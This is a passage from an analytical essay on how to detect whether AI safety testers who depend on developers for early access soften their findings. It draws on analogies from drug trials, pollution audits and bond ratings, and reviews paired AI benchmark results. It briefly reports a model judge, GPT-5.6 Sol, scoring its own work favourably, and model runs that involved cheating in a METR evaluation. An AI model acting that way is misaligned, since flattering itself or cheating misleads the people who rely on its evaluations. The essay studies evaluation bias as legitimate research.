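The original divergence was +15 points. The access-dependent tester's two results differ by 11 points, and the two testers' results after release differ by the other 4. Extra time or a different version of the model can't explain those 4 points, because both testers had the same time and the same model.

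The access-dependent tester may also soften its second result, because even though the model is now public, the tester still wants access to the next one. The softening will be in the 4 points if the tester softens both results equally, and in the 11 points if it softens only the first. In the latter case, it will be mixed up with the effects of extra time and any change to the model. The tester could clear up part of this by also repeating its early test after release under the original limits.

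If the testers get the same model and choose which tests to run from the same list, an analyst can also see whether the one that depends on the developer for access tends to pick tests that make the model look safer.

The 4 points may also reflect a lasting difference in the two testers' skill or method. To allow for that, the analyst needs to compare their results on models from developers that neither tester depends on.

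#### How K-Bench subtracts a judge's strictness

Brueckner and colleagues had a similar problem with the judges in K-Bench. Three language models marked every run out of ten, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models under test. The researchers wanted to know whether these two favoured their own work. A judge's mark for itself can't show this, because the mark also depends on how strict the judge is and how good its work was. They therefore used this formula:

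self-preference = (judge's average for itself − judge's average for other models) − (peers' average for the judge − peers' average for other models)

The first bracket compares two marks from the same judge, so its general strictness cancels out. The second removes the real difference in quality, as the other judges saw it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are

(7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 2.84 − 2.01 = +0.83

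For Grok 4.5 the result is only +0.11.

GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself, even though it gave itself a slightly lower mark than the other judges gave it (7.90 against 8.10). It marked nearly every other model down by much more, which a direct comparison of those two scores would have missed. The favour was large enough to matter, because GPT-5.6 Sol led the overall ranking by only 0.42 points and was the only judge to put itself first.

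The formula assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model, and GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't. Its marks for the other eight models were between 0.37 and 1.82 points below those of its peers. Some of the smallest gaps were for the weakest models, whose marks were already near the bottom of the scale and couldn't fall much further. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol look less strict on average than it was, so the +0.83 estimate of its self-preference is probably too low. Four models from other companies had marks high enough to avoid this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol marked them down by an average of 1.53 points and itself by 0.21, which would put its self-preference at about +1.3.

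The same arithmetic works for people who test models:

favour = (tester's average for its partners' models − its average for other models) − (the same difference for unaffiliated testers)

Suppose an access-dependent tester reports average hacking scores of 24% for models from developers that give it access and 30% for other models. Unaffiliated testers get 33% and 34% on the same models. The partners' models score 6 points below the others with the first tester but only 1 point below with the unaffiliated testers, a difference of −6 − (−1) = −5 points. The first tester therefore scores its partners' models 5 points lower than its general strictness would explain, which favours the partners because a lower hacking score makes a model look less dangerous.

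All the results should come from after release, with equal testing time, or the effect of a short early window will look like favour. Even then, a tester may know its partners' models better than other models and get higher scores from them, which would hide some softening. Brueckner and colleagues met a similar ambiguity when GPT-5.6 Sol gave high marks to a model from the same company. They could not tell whether the marks came from recognising a related model or from a genuine difference with the other judges over quality.

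### Blind regrading

The designs so far compare results from separate runs. In blind regrading, unaffiliated readers judge the early tester's transcripts, the records of what the model did, without knowing who ran the test. The runs are the same, so neither extra effort nor a new version of the model can explain a different result. Clinical trials use blinded assessors for much the same reason.

Blind readers would have been useful in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted runs with cheating. They could have decided which runs involved cheating without knowing whether a strict or lenient decision would please anyone, though they couldn't have said which scoring rule was right.

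Hiding the tester's name may not be enough to conceal its identity. Brueckner and colleagues removed model names from what their judges saw and withheld the cost of each run, which could have revealed the company. They acknowledge that writing style remained as a clue. A tester's transcripts also contain its scaffold's prompts and output format, which an experienced reader might recognise. The analyst should convert all transcripts to a common format and mix the early ones with some from later tests.

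Readers will also grade the same transcript differently. In K-Bench, the judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, but their average marks differed by up to a point out of ten. For scientific accuracy, two judges were within a point on only about 60% of runs. The same readers should therefore grade both testers' transcripts. Suppose the early tester counted 30 successes in 100 hacking attempts and the readers count 36. The readers might just be more generous. But if the later tester counted 40 and the same readers count 41, generosity explains about 1 of the 6 extra successes.

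The analyst can also check the wording by asking readers to choose from a set of prepared conclusions, such as "the model cannot reliably break into networks" and "the model sometimes breaks into networks". The analyst then compares their choice with what the tester wrote.

Regrading the transcripts of a test can't reveal whether the tester put in less effort in order to favour the developer. If the tester stopped after four days, the transcripts can't show what the model would have done in ten. Regrading also requires the tester to hand over all the transcripts, and developers may object because some contain confidential material, such as the model's chain of thought.

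### Comparing a report's numbers with its wording

The easiest method is to compare the numbers in a report with the conclusion the tester drew from them, which requires no new tests or transcripts. Unequal effort doesn't affect this comparison, because the conclusion should match the numbers however long the tester worked.

Medical researchers call the mismatch "spin", a term for reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. In *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007) studied 124 meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of several studies) of drugs for high blood pressure. They counted a result as favourable if it favoured the drug and was statistically significant, and separately judged whether the conclusion favoured the drug.

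Of the 49 meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55%) had favourable results but 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions. At least 18 therefore drew favourable conclusions from results that were not favourable. Ties to one company made no significant difference to the results, but after allowing for the quality of the work, meta-analyses with such ties had about five times the odds of a favourable conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 17). The conclusions of meta-analyses with non-profit funding closely matched their results.

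This is the pattern we would expect if authors softened the wording and left the numbers alone. The judgements are partly subjective, though. A second reader, who did not know about the financial ties, checked 24 of the meta-analyses. Agreement was 0.74 for results and 0.60 for conclusions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main reader did know about the ties. An accompanying editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, mentioned this weakness and the somewhat arbitrary measure of ties, but still described the key findings as likely to be robust.

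Later evidence is less clear. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin, including the one on blood pressure drugs. They could combine seven of these, covering 1,110 studies, to see whether industry funding mattered. Industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin as others, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34, so there may be no difference. The seven reports defined spin differently, which might have hidden a real difference. Of the 34 reports in the review that assessed published articles, only 2 hid the author, funding source or journal from the people assessing them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, an article on artificially sweetened drinks, cites earlier research that did find more mismatches in industry-sponsored work.

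Spin is common, whoever funds the research. In the reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, a median of 57% of trial abstracts contained spin. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, mostly as optimistic language about disappointing results. Reviewers at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, found spin in 55 of the 64 draft reports covered by *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*. The institute doesn't sell drugs, so commercial sponsorship is not the only reason authors overstate their findings.

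Reassuring wording in an early AI report is weak evidence that access influenced the tester. The analyst also has to know how often unaffiliated testers use such wording. One way to find out is to give some readers only the numbers and others only the summaries, and ask both groups to rate how reassuring the findings are. Suppose the summary is more reassuring than the numbers in 6 of 20 reports by access-dependent testers, but in only 2 of 20 by unaffiliated ones. Fisher's exact test comparing these proportions gives p = 0.24, so 20 reports of each kind would not be enough to show a difference of this size. The difference might also arise because some unaffiliated testers exaggerate danger to attract attention.

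Chiu and colleagues note that when a trial fails to show that one treatment is better than another, authors often conclude that the two are equally good. This form of spin would be especially easy to repeat in AI reports. A tester who runs a small test and finds no significant increase in hacking ability might report that the new model is no more dangerous than the last one, even though a larger test might have found an increase.

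Even subtle wording can influence readers. Chiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which cancer researchers judged a treatment more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, even though they also judged the trial less rigorous.

When a developer has the right to edit a tester's summary, as Anthropic did with some of METR's, a mismatch between the wording and the numbers doesn't show who caused it. If the tester softened the analysis itself, the wording may still match the numbers, because both are too reassuring.

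The table shows where each design could detect softening. None of the designs would reveal that a tester had withheld a result, because they all start from results or transcripts that testers have disclosed.

| Design | Choice of tests | Effort | Analysis | Wording | Decision to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the early test with equal effort | no | if the later tester matches the time and tokens allowed, not those used | yes | no | no |
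| Regression on relative effort | no | if the analyst uses the time and tokens allowed, not those used | yes | no | no |
| Measures that flatter in opposite directions | no | if the tester held back only on dangerous abilities | yes | no | no |
| Both testers measuring again after release | if each tester chooses its own tests | yes, with a rerun under the early limits | yes, with a rerun under the early limits | no | no |
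| Blind regrading | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Comparing numbers with wording | no | no | no | yes | no |

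## What have paired comparisons found in medicine, auditing and credit rating?

Researchers in other fields have compared two judgements of the same thing, one by an assessor with a reason to favour a particular answer and one by an assessor with no such reason. Four such studies, of drug trials, medical assessments, factory pollution and bonds, all found that the first assessor's judgements leaned towards the favoured answer. The studies vary in how well they rule out other causes, and the strongest on this point assigned the assessors at random.

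### Two judgements of the same evidence

Drug trials in the United States can leave two records, one with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one in a medical journal. A company seeking approval for a drug must register its trials with the FDA and state beforehand how it will analyse them. It later hands over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 12 antidepressants.

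The FDA's records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues matched the trials to journal articles by drug, dose, number of patients, length and principal investigator.

| FDA's judgement | In a journal as positive | In a journal as not positive | Not in a journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials reported in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of the full 74 (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data.

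Turner and colleagues used a sign test. The effect was larger in the journals for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. If larger and smaller effects had been equally likely, the probability of all 12 differences going in the same direction would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The test used one sign per drug, so several trials of the same drug were not counted as independent evidence.

Missing trials and favourable reporting contributed about equally to the gap between 94% and 51%. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%, so the drop from 94% to 73% comes from how the articles presented their results. Unpublished trials account for the remaining drop to 51%.

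In all 11 cases where a published article disagreed with the FDA about a trial, the article favoured the drug. In each trial, the result for the main outcome named in advance was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one. An analyst who had only the published pairs would have found these 11 cases but missed the 23 unpublished trials, only one of which the FDA had judged positive. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because the FDA's list included trials regardless of their results. An analyst would need a similar list to count unpublished AI tests.

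Both records describe the same patients, so unequal effort can't explain the lean. The difference lay in which analysis was treated as the main one, and the FDA held companies to the one they had chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues claim that fixing the analysis beforehand limits false positives, not that the chosen analysis is always the best one.

The study does not establish who caused the lean. Companies may not have submitted disappointing results, or journal editors may have rejected them. All the trials had industry sponsors, so there was no comparison with researchers who had no commercial interest.

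#### Assessors who know the treatment

An assessor can be biased without any financial motive. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. Both judged the same yes-or-no outcome, which in most trials was subjective, such as how well a patient could function. The main analysis covered 21 trials.

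For each trial, the researchers compared the two assessors' odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so for a bad outcome a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

Misclassifying a few patients was enough to produce this bias. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and a blinded assessor finds that 15 treated patients and 20 untreated ones did badly. The odds ratio is (15/85)/(20/80) = 0.71. An unblinded assessor counts 3 fewer bad outcomes among treated patients and 3 more among untreated ones, which gives (12/88)/(23/77) = 0.46. Changing the verdict on 6 of the 200 patients has lowered the odds ratio by about 35%, exaggerating the treatment's benefit. In the real trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues attributed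 the bias to misclassifying a median of 3% of patients.

The two assessors disagreed much more often than that. In the 12 trials with data on this, they agreed on a median of 78% of assessments. Most of the disagreements must have offset one another, and the bias came from the small remainder that leaned one way. If blind readers regrade an AI tester's transcripts, their rate of agreement with the tester will therefore be a poor measure of bias, and the analyst will need to know which way the disagreements go.

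Comparing assessors within a trial has the same advantage as comparing testers on the same model. In a follow-up, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson explains that comparing blinded trials with other trials is less reliable because trials reported as double-blind may also be larger and better run in other ways, which could affect their results.

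These comparisons set out to measure how knowing the treatment affects an assessor's judgement, but other differences between assessors could also contribute to the gap in their results. For example, one might examine patients in person while the other watches recordings. The finding applies best to AI results that require judgement, such as whether a model cheated or meant to deceive. It is less relevant when software checks whether the model found a password.

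### Assigning auditors at random

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested this arrangement with 473 factories. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same techniques.

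Where factories still chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. About 73% of them were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

These pairs are strong evidence that the audit reports were wrong, but they don't fully explain why. Factories knew when the auditor was coming, while the colleges arrived unannounced, so a factory could have run its pollution controls properly for the audit and switched them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading and the college a high one. This is unlikely to have produced so many readings just under the limit, but it could account for part of the gap.

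Duflo and colleagues got around this by changing the arrangement for about half the factories, which they chose at random. For those factories:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- the colleges checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Random assignment makes the two groups of factories alike on average, apart from the new arrangement. Factories in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, and any differences in equipment or skill between auditors and colleges should also affect both groups. These factors can create a gap between the audit and the check, but they shouldn't make it larger in one group. If the gap is smaller under the new arrangement by more than chance would explain, the arrangement is the cause.

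The particle readings show the calculation. The figures are the share of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors | Colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

The new arrangement therefore reduced the gap by about 29 points. Across all pollutants, it cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The remaining 25-point gap suggests that some false reports continued.

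Duflo and colleagues tested whether better auditors could explain the difference by looking at audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once, as 15 out of 34 did in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new arrangement. The estimate for the gap between audit and check was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

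#### What the experiment leaves open

The new arrangement changed how much work auditors did, as well as how much they depended on the factories. Auditors now received 45,000 rupees per audit, while factories that chose their own auditors reported paying about 24,000. The lower price would not have covered the cost of proper sampling at most factories, so some auditors had probably been inventing figures without taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, checks and bonuses, because the sample was too small to test each one separately.

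There is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, since reported pollution rose sharply under the new arrangement when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that higher pay without checks would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. The experiment shows that the old arrangement as a whole caused much of the false reporting, but not how much would have remained if factories had kept choosing their auditors and paid them properly.

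Low effort also had a different effect in Gujarat than it has on a hacking test. Auditors in Gujarat who took no sample could write down any number, and they tended to choose one that suited the client. An AI tester who runs short of time still has to report what the model did.

A factory's pollution readings don't rise the longer someone tests it, whereas models' scores on hacking tests tend to rise with the tester's effort. If the college had come back another day, the smoke might have been dirtier or cleaner. The median check in the new arrangement took place 10 days after the audit, and there is no reason why that delay alone should push readings up. It is therefore much more reasonable to start by assuming an even split between positive and negative divergences for factories than for models.

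Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, apparently because they expected more truthful reports. Better early testing of AI models might similarly lead developers to fix more faults before release. An analyst who compared only later results would then mistake an improvement in the models for a difference between testers.

### When the dependent assessor knows more

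Dependence may also bring better information. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978, before and after S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In a summary of the study, they put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. They estimate that this saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest,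 in 1974 dollars.

Moody's serves as a control. If the economy had improved or bonds had become safer, both agencies should have raised their ratings, so a rise at S&P relative to Moody's needs another explanation. But S&P chose when to switch, and it might have changed its methods at the same time. To address this, Jiang and colleagues looked at which ratings rose. They found the increase only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain by pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

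Issuers also paid the agency used as the control. A comparison made only after the switch would have found no difference between the two agencies, even if both were too generous. For the same reason, agreement between two AI testers is weak evidence that their results are unbiased if both need the developer's permission.

A change in payment terms like S&P's could also be studied in AI if a tester began taking payment from one developer but not from others. An analyst could then check whether the tester's results for that developer's models became more favourable relative to its results for other developers' models. The analyst would also have to check that the tester had not gained more time or better access along with the payment.

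#### Contrary evidence on ratings

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later paper, accepts that ratings rose but doubts that the rise was a favour, arguing that issuers who pay an agency also share more private information with it. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. If the agencies had merely been generous, their ratings should have become less accurate.

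Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about most issuers and still do favours for some. The finding matters for AI because early testers sometimes have the model's full reasoning or the developer's advice on how to run it. An early report may be more reassuring than a later one because the early tester understood the model better. Comparing the two results doesn't show which tester was closer to the truth. Researchers could check bond ratings against defaults. The nearest equivalent for a dangerous ability is a later demonstration that the model has it, but no demonstration can prove that a model lacks an ability.

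More recent ratings don't show a consistent lean. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers, including S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Neither way of charging produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

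Taken alone, Qin and Zhou's comparison of Egan-Jones with Fitch might suggest that being paid by issuers makes agencies more lenient. Their comparison with S&P alone would suggest the opposite. Agencies have their own rating habits, and a study with only one investor-paid agency can't separate that agency's habits from the effect of how it is paid. AI comparisons that rely on one unaffiliated tester have the same weakness.

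### Randomising who tests AI models

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to measure softening without first estimating the effect of extra time. For each new model, an outside tester could be given early access under one of two sets of terms, chosen at random. Under the usual terms, the developer chooses the tester and can refuse access next time. Under protected terms, a third party chooses and pays the tester, and guarantees future access regardless of what the tester reports. The fee, number of days, token budget and model version would be the same under both, so that, unlike in Gujarat, effort would not change along with dependence.

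An unaffiliated tester would then repeat every test after release. Then

effect of dependence = average divergence under usual terms − average divergence under protected terms

Suppose the averages on hacking tests are +14 and +9 points. The later tester's extra time should add about the same amount to both, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of dependence. This estimate includes softening through reduced effort, because a tester who stops early to please the developer was given as much time as everyone else.

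The drawback is that such a study needs many models. If divergences have a standard deviation of 10 points, it would need about 63 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of factories to study, but there are far fewer frontier models.

A more efficient study would give every model two early testers and randomly choose which one gets the protected terms. The model's ability then cancels out, and the study doesn't need a later test. If the difference between the two testers' scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, fewer than 20 models would be enough to detect the same 5-point effect. Each tester should work under both sets of terms on different models, as some of the audit firms did, so that the result doesn't depend on which tester is more skilled.

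Because there are few developers, a tester with protected access to one model may also want the same developer's next model on the usual terms, and so still have a reason to be tactful. The protection would have to cover the developer's later models too, which means drawing lots among testers, for terms of several years, instead of among models. But there are few outside testers, and comparing a handful of them would bring back the problem Qin and Zhou had with Egan-Jones.

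The effects of an experiment can also spread from one group to the other. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old arrangement after the colleges had recently checked one of those auditors' clients. AI testers who know that someone will compare their reports may likewise become more careful under both sets of terms, and the study would then underestimate how much they normally soften their findings.

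A developer would also have to agree to all this. In Gujarat, the pollution regulator took part in the experiment and could order factories to accept their assigned auditors. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to admit outside testers, so those with the most to fear from a candid report could decline to take part.

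## What do the paired AI results published so far show?

Many published pairs cover ordinary benchmarks, because developers announce scores at launch and other organisations then run the same tests. Few cover dangerous abilities, which are the main concern of outside testers with early access.

### Developers' benchmark scores

The largest collection of paired results is in *Close, But How Close?*, a March 2026 study from SPAR, a research programme in which newcomers to AI safety work with experienced mentors. The study was mainly about the gap between American and Chinese AI, but it also compared developers' published scores with independent scores for the same models. Across 194 pairs, the published scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in this respect (p = 0.29), but a real difference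 could have gone undetected.

SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the project drew its pairs from three databases containing about 7,700 scores in total. A language model matched names that referred to the same model, since one database might list "GPT-5 (high)" and another "gpt-5-high". The project then checked whether the two scores in each pair came from the same model variant, benchmark version and method. It rated a pair Gold if all three matched, Silver if one was uncertain and Bronze if the methods clearly differed. The project ended up with few pairs, mainly because most benchmarks appeared in only one database.

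The check on methods is the least reliable. Where a source described its set-up in too little detail, language models judged whether the methods matched, so some pairs probably have undetected differences in prompts, tools or the number of attempts. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems, and one of the most serious was a bias towards reasoning variants. If an independent tester ran a model at low, medium and high reasoning settings and the developer published a single score, the divergence depends on which of the three results is paired with the developer's score.

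SPAR's two accounts also differ on the size of the lean. *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the mean, but the headline mean is 5.0 points. SPAR describes the gaps as skewed, so perhaps most are small and a few large ones pull up the average. A gap of 0.2 points might then be typical of a single pair, but not of the mean. The 5.0 figure comes with a confidence interval and seems the better one to use, though the conflict is a reason for some caution.

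A lean of 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, and therefore a standard deviation of about 11 points if the 194 pairs were independent. They probably weren't, because they come from only 15 benchmarks, with about 13 pairs each. If results on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.2, the 194 pairs would give only as much information as about 57 independent pairs, and the interval would widen to roughly 2.2 to 7.8 points, which still excludes zero.

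The cause is harder to establish. Developers know how to get the best from their own models, while an independent tester who runs hundreds of models tends to give them all the same standard set-up. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much the set-up can affect a model's results.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which is only 10.3% of the possible combinations of configuration and benchmark. Many of the other scores must be missing for innocent reasons, since nobody tests every old model on every new benchmark. But if a developer's scores have a standard error of 3 points and it publishes only those above the model's true ability, the published scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Selecting scores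 this way would count as softening even if the developer ran every test properly.

Lin and Lin studied how to rank models, not whether scores favour developers, but their data also suggest that test conditions are hard to match. In one check they removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had reported results under conflicting protocols.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight GPQA Diamond scores found a much smaller average divergence, +0.66 points, and the upper end of its interval was well below SPAR's 5.0. Tools and set-up may raise scores less on a multiple-choice science test than on other benchmarks in SPAR's collection. SPAR acknowledges that its method can't detect whether a developer trained a model on a benchmark's questions, which would raise both scores and leave the divergence unchanged.

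#### One prompt out of forty

Another way to check a published score is to compare it with the scores other reasonable set-ups would have given. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, did this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so software can compare meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task, and a popular leaderboard reports results for only one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small open models on 11 tasks, using about 40 instructions per task.

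For most of the models, the reported scores tended to be above the median of the scores from alternative instructions. If the leaderboard's instructions were typical, about half of the reported scores would be above it. Three models from the BGE family were exceptions, with reported scores near the bottom of the range on three of the tasks, apparently because the default instruction suited them badly.

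Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare the pattern to a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the most favourable one. They stress that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development. They found that trying even a small set of instructions could raise a score by up to 10 percentage points. The pattern may also arise because a model does best with the kind of instruction it saw in training, in which case the reported score would fairly reflect how the model performs when used properly.

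The finding is weak evidence about developers in general because it covers only six models, three of which are different sizes of the same model. However, only the instruction varies, so the comparison avoids most of the other mismatches that affect SPAR's pairs.

### How o3's scores fell

One of two well-known gaps from 2024 and 2025 involving OpenAI's o3 model was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% when it announced o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI, which had built the test with funding from OpenAI, ran the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, roughly 15 points lower. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of the problems.

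The other gap is more relevant to the question about outside testers, because ARC Prize produced both results. It used the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that predates the games of ARC-AGI-3. In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to a preview of o3, which scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much compute. In April 2025, the released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. Using the lower preview score, the divergence is about +23 points.

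OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, used less computing power and had been tuned for everyday use. That change explains much of the gap between the two ARC-AGI scores, and ARC Prize published the lower score as readily as the higher one. An analyst who recorded only the direction of each gap would still have counted two positive divergences here, with the ARC-AGI one coming from an outside tester that depended on OpenAI for early access.

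### Why these pairs bear on developers

Almost all early scores so far come from developers, who want high benchmark scores to advertise and can spend months getting them. On ordinary benchmarks, both this effort and any softening raise the divergence. Outside testers have much less time and little reason to inflate a mathematics score.

We therefore can't infer how METR or AISI report dangerous abilities from a 5-point lean in developers' benchmark scores. We would need early results from METR and AISI on those abilities, each paired with a later result.

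### Pairs on dangerous abilities

METR's pre-release estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes (Longterm Wiki, *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*). In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours. The shorter, pre-release estimate was more favourable to the developer.

However, METR re-estimated other models at the same time, including some that were already public when it made both estimates. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had first posted about a month after the model's release, rose by 11%. Early access can't explain any of these changes. A 35% fall is proportionally as large as a 54% rise, so the change for GPT-5 was no larger than the smaller of the two GPT-4 changes.

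The estimates are also imprecise. For the closely related GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. An estimate 55% higher would still fall well within that range.

#### METR's evaluations in 2026

METR evaluated Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before release, between June and September 2026. None of these evaluations has an obvious later evaluation of the same model to compare it with. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of 6 October, reports that the last logged update to METR's time horizons was on 8 May. As of 6 October, then, METR's page had no post-release time horizons for these models to compare with its pre-release findings.

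The early findings also differ in form. For Mythos 5, METR reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but did not give a time horizon. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests, including one on open-ended research and one on judging philosophical and other conceptual arguments. For Opus 5.5, METR also had ten business days and used five tasks. METR gave time horizons only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and considered none of the three figures robust.

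In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. These additions should help measure very capable models, but they also mean that a new time horizon can't be paired closely with an old one, even for the same model.

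Later evidence supports one unflattering qualitative finding from before Mythos 5's release, though the evidence is not specific to that model. METR had seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. In the November tests, models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

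#### A changed checkpoint

The results for Claude Mythos Preview show how a difference between the versions tested can look like bias. METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early version, and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). In a LessWrong comment, Alexander Barry points out that AISI's first results also came from the early version, which seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April.

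AISI's first figures would therefore look more reassuring than later tests of the launch version. AISI has since reported results on some benchmarks for both versions, so an analyst could measure the effect of the version difference and subtract it. Few other early testers have published data that would allow this.

#### Later testers with something to sell

Two testers also published results on GPT-5's hacking ability. Before release, OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for high hacking ability. Soon after the release in August 2025, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, reported that using GPT-5 had more than doubled the performance of XBOW's hacking agent.

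The two results differ in the direction one would expect from softening, but OpenAI and XBOW measured different things. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a threshold, while XBOW compared it with the models it had used before, inside a scaffold built for hacking, so both findings could be right. XBOW also had a commercial interest in its result, which advertised its scaffold as well as the model. Even a tester that has no agreement with the developer may have its own reasons to prefer a striking answer.

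Prime Intellect, which sells computing and tools for training AI, ran a more systematic test. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the training method of a small language model. Each run used eight high-end chips, and some lasted more than a week. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI had reported running a related task on a single chip for less than a day.

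Each model's score is the share of a fixed gap that it closed. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes each model's best result after 24 hours, which I convert to the same scale.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

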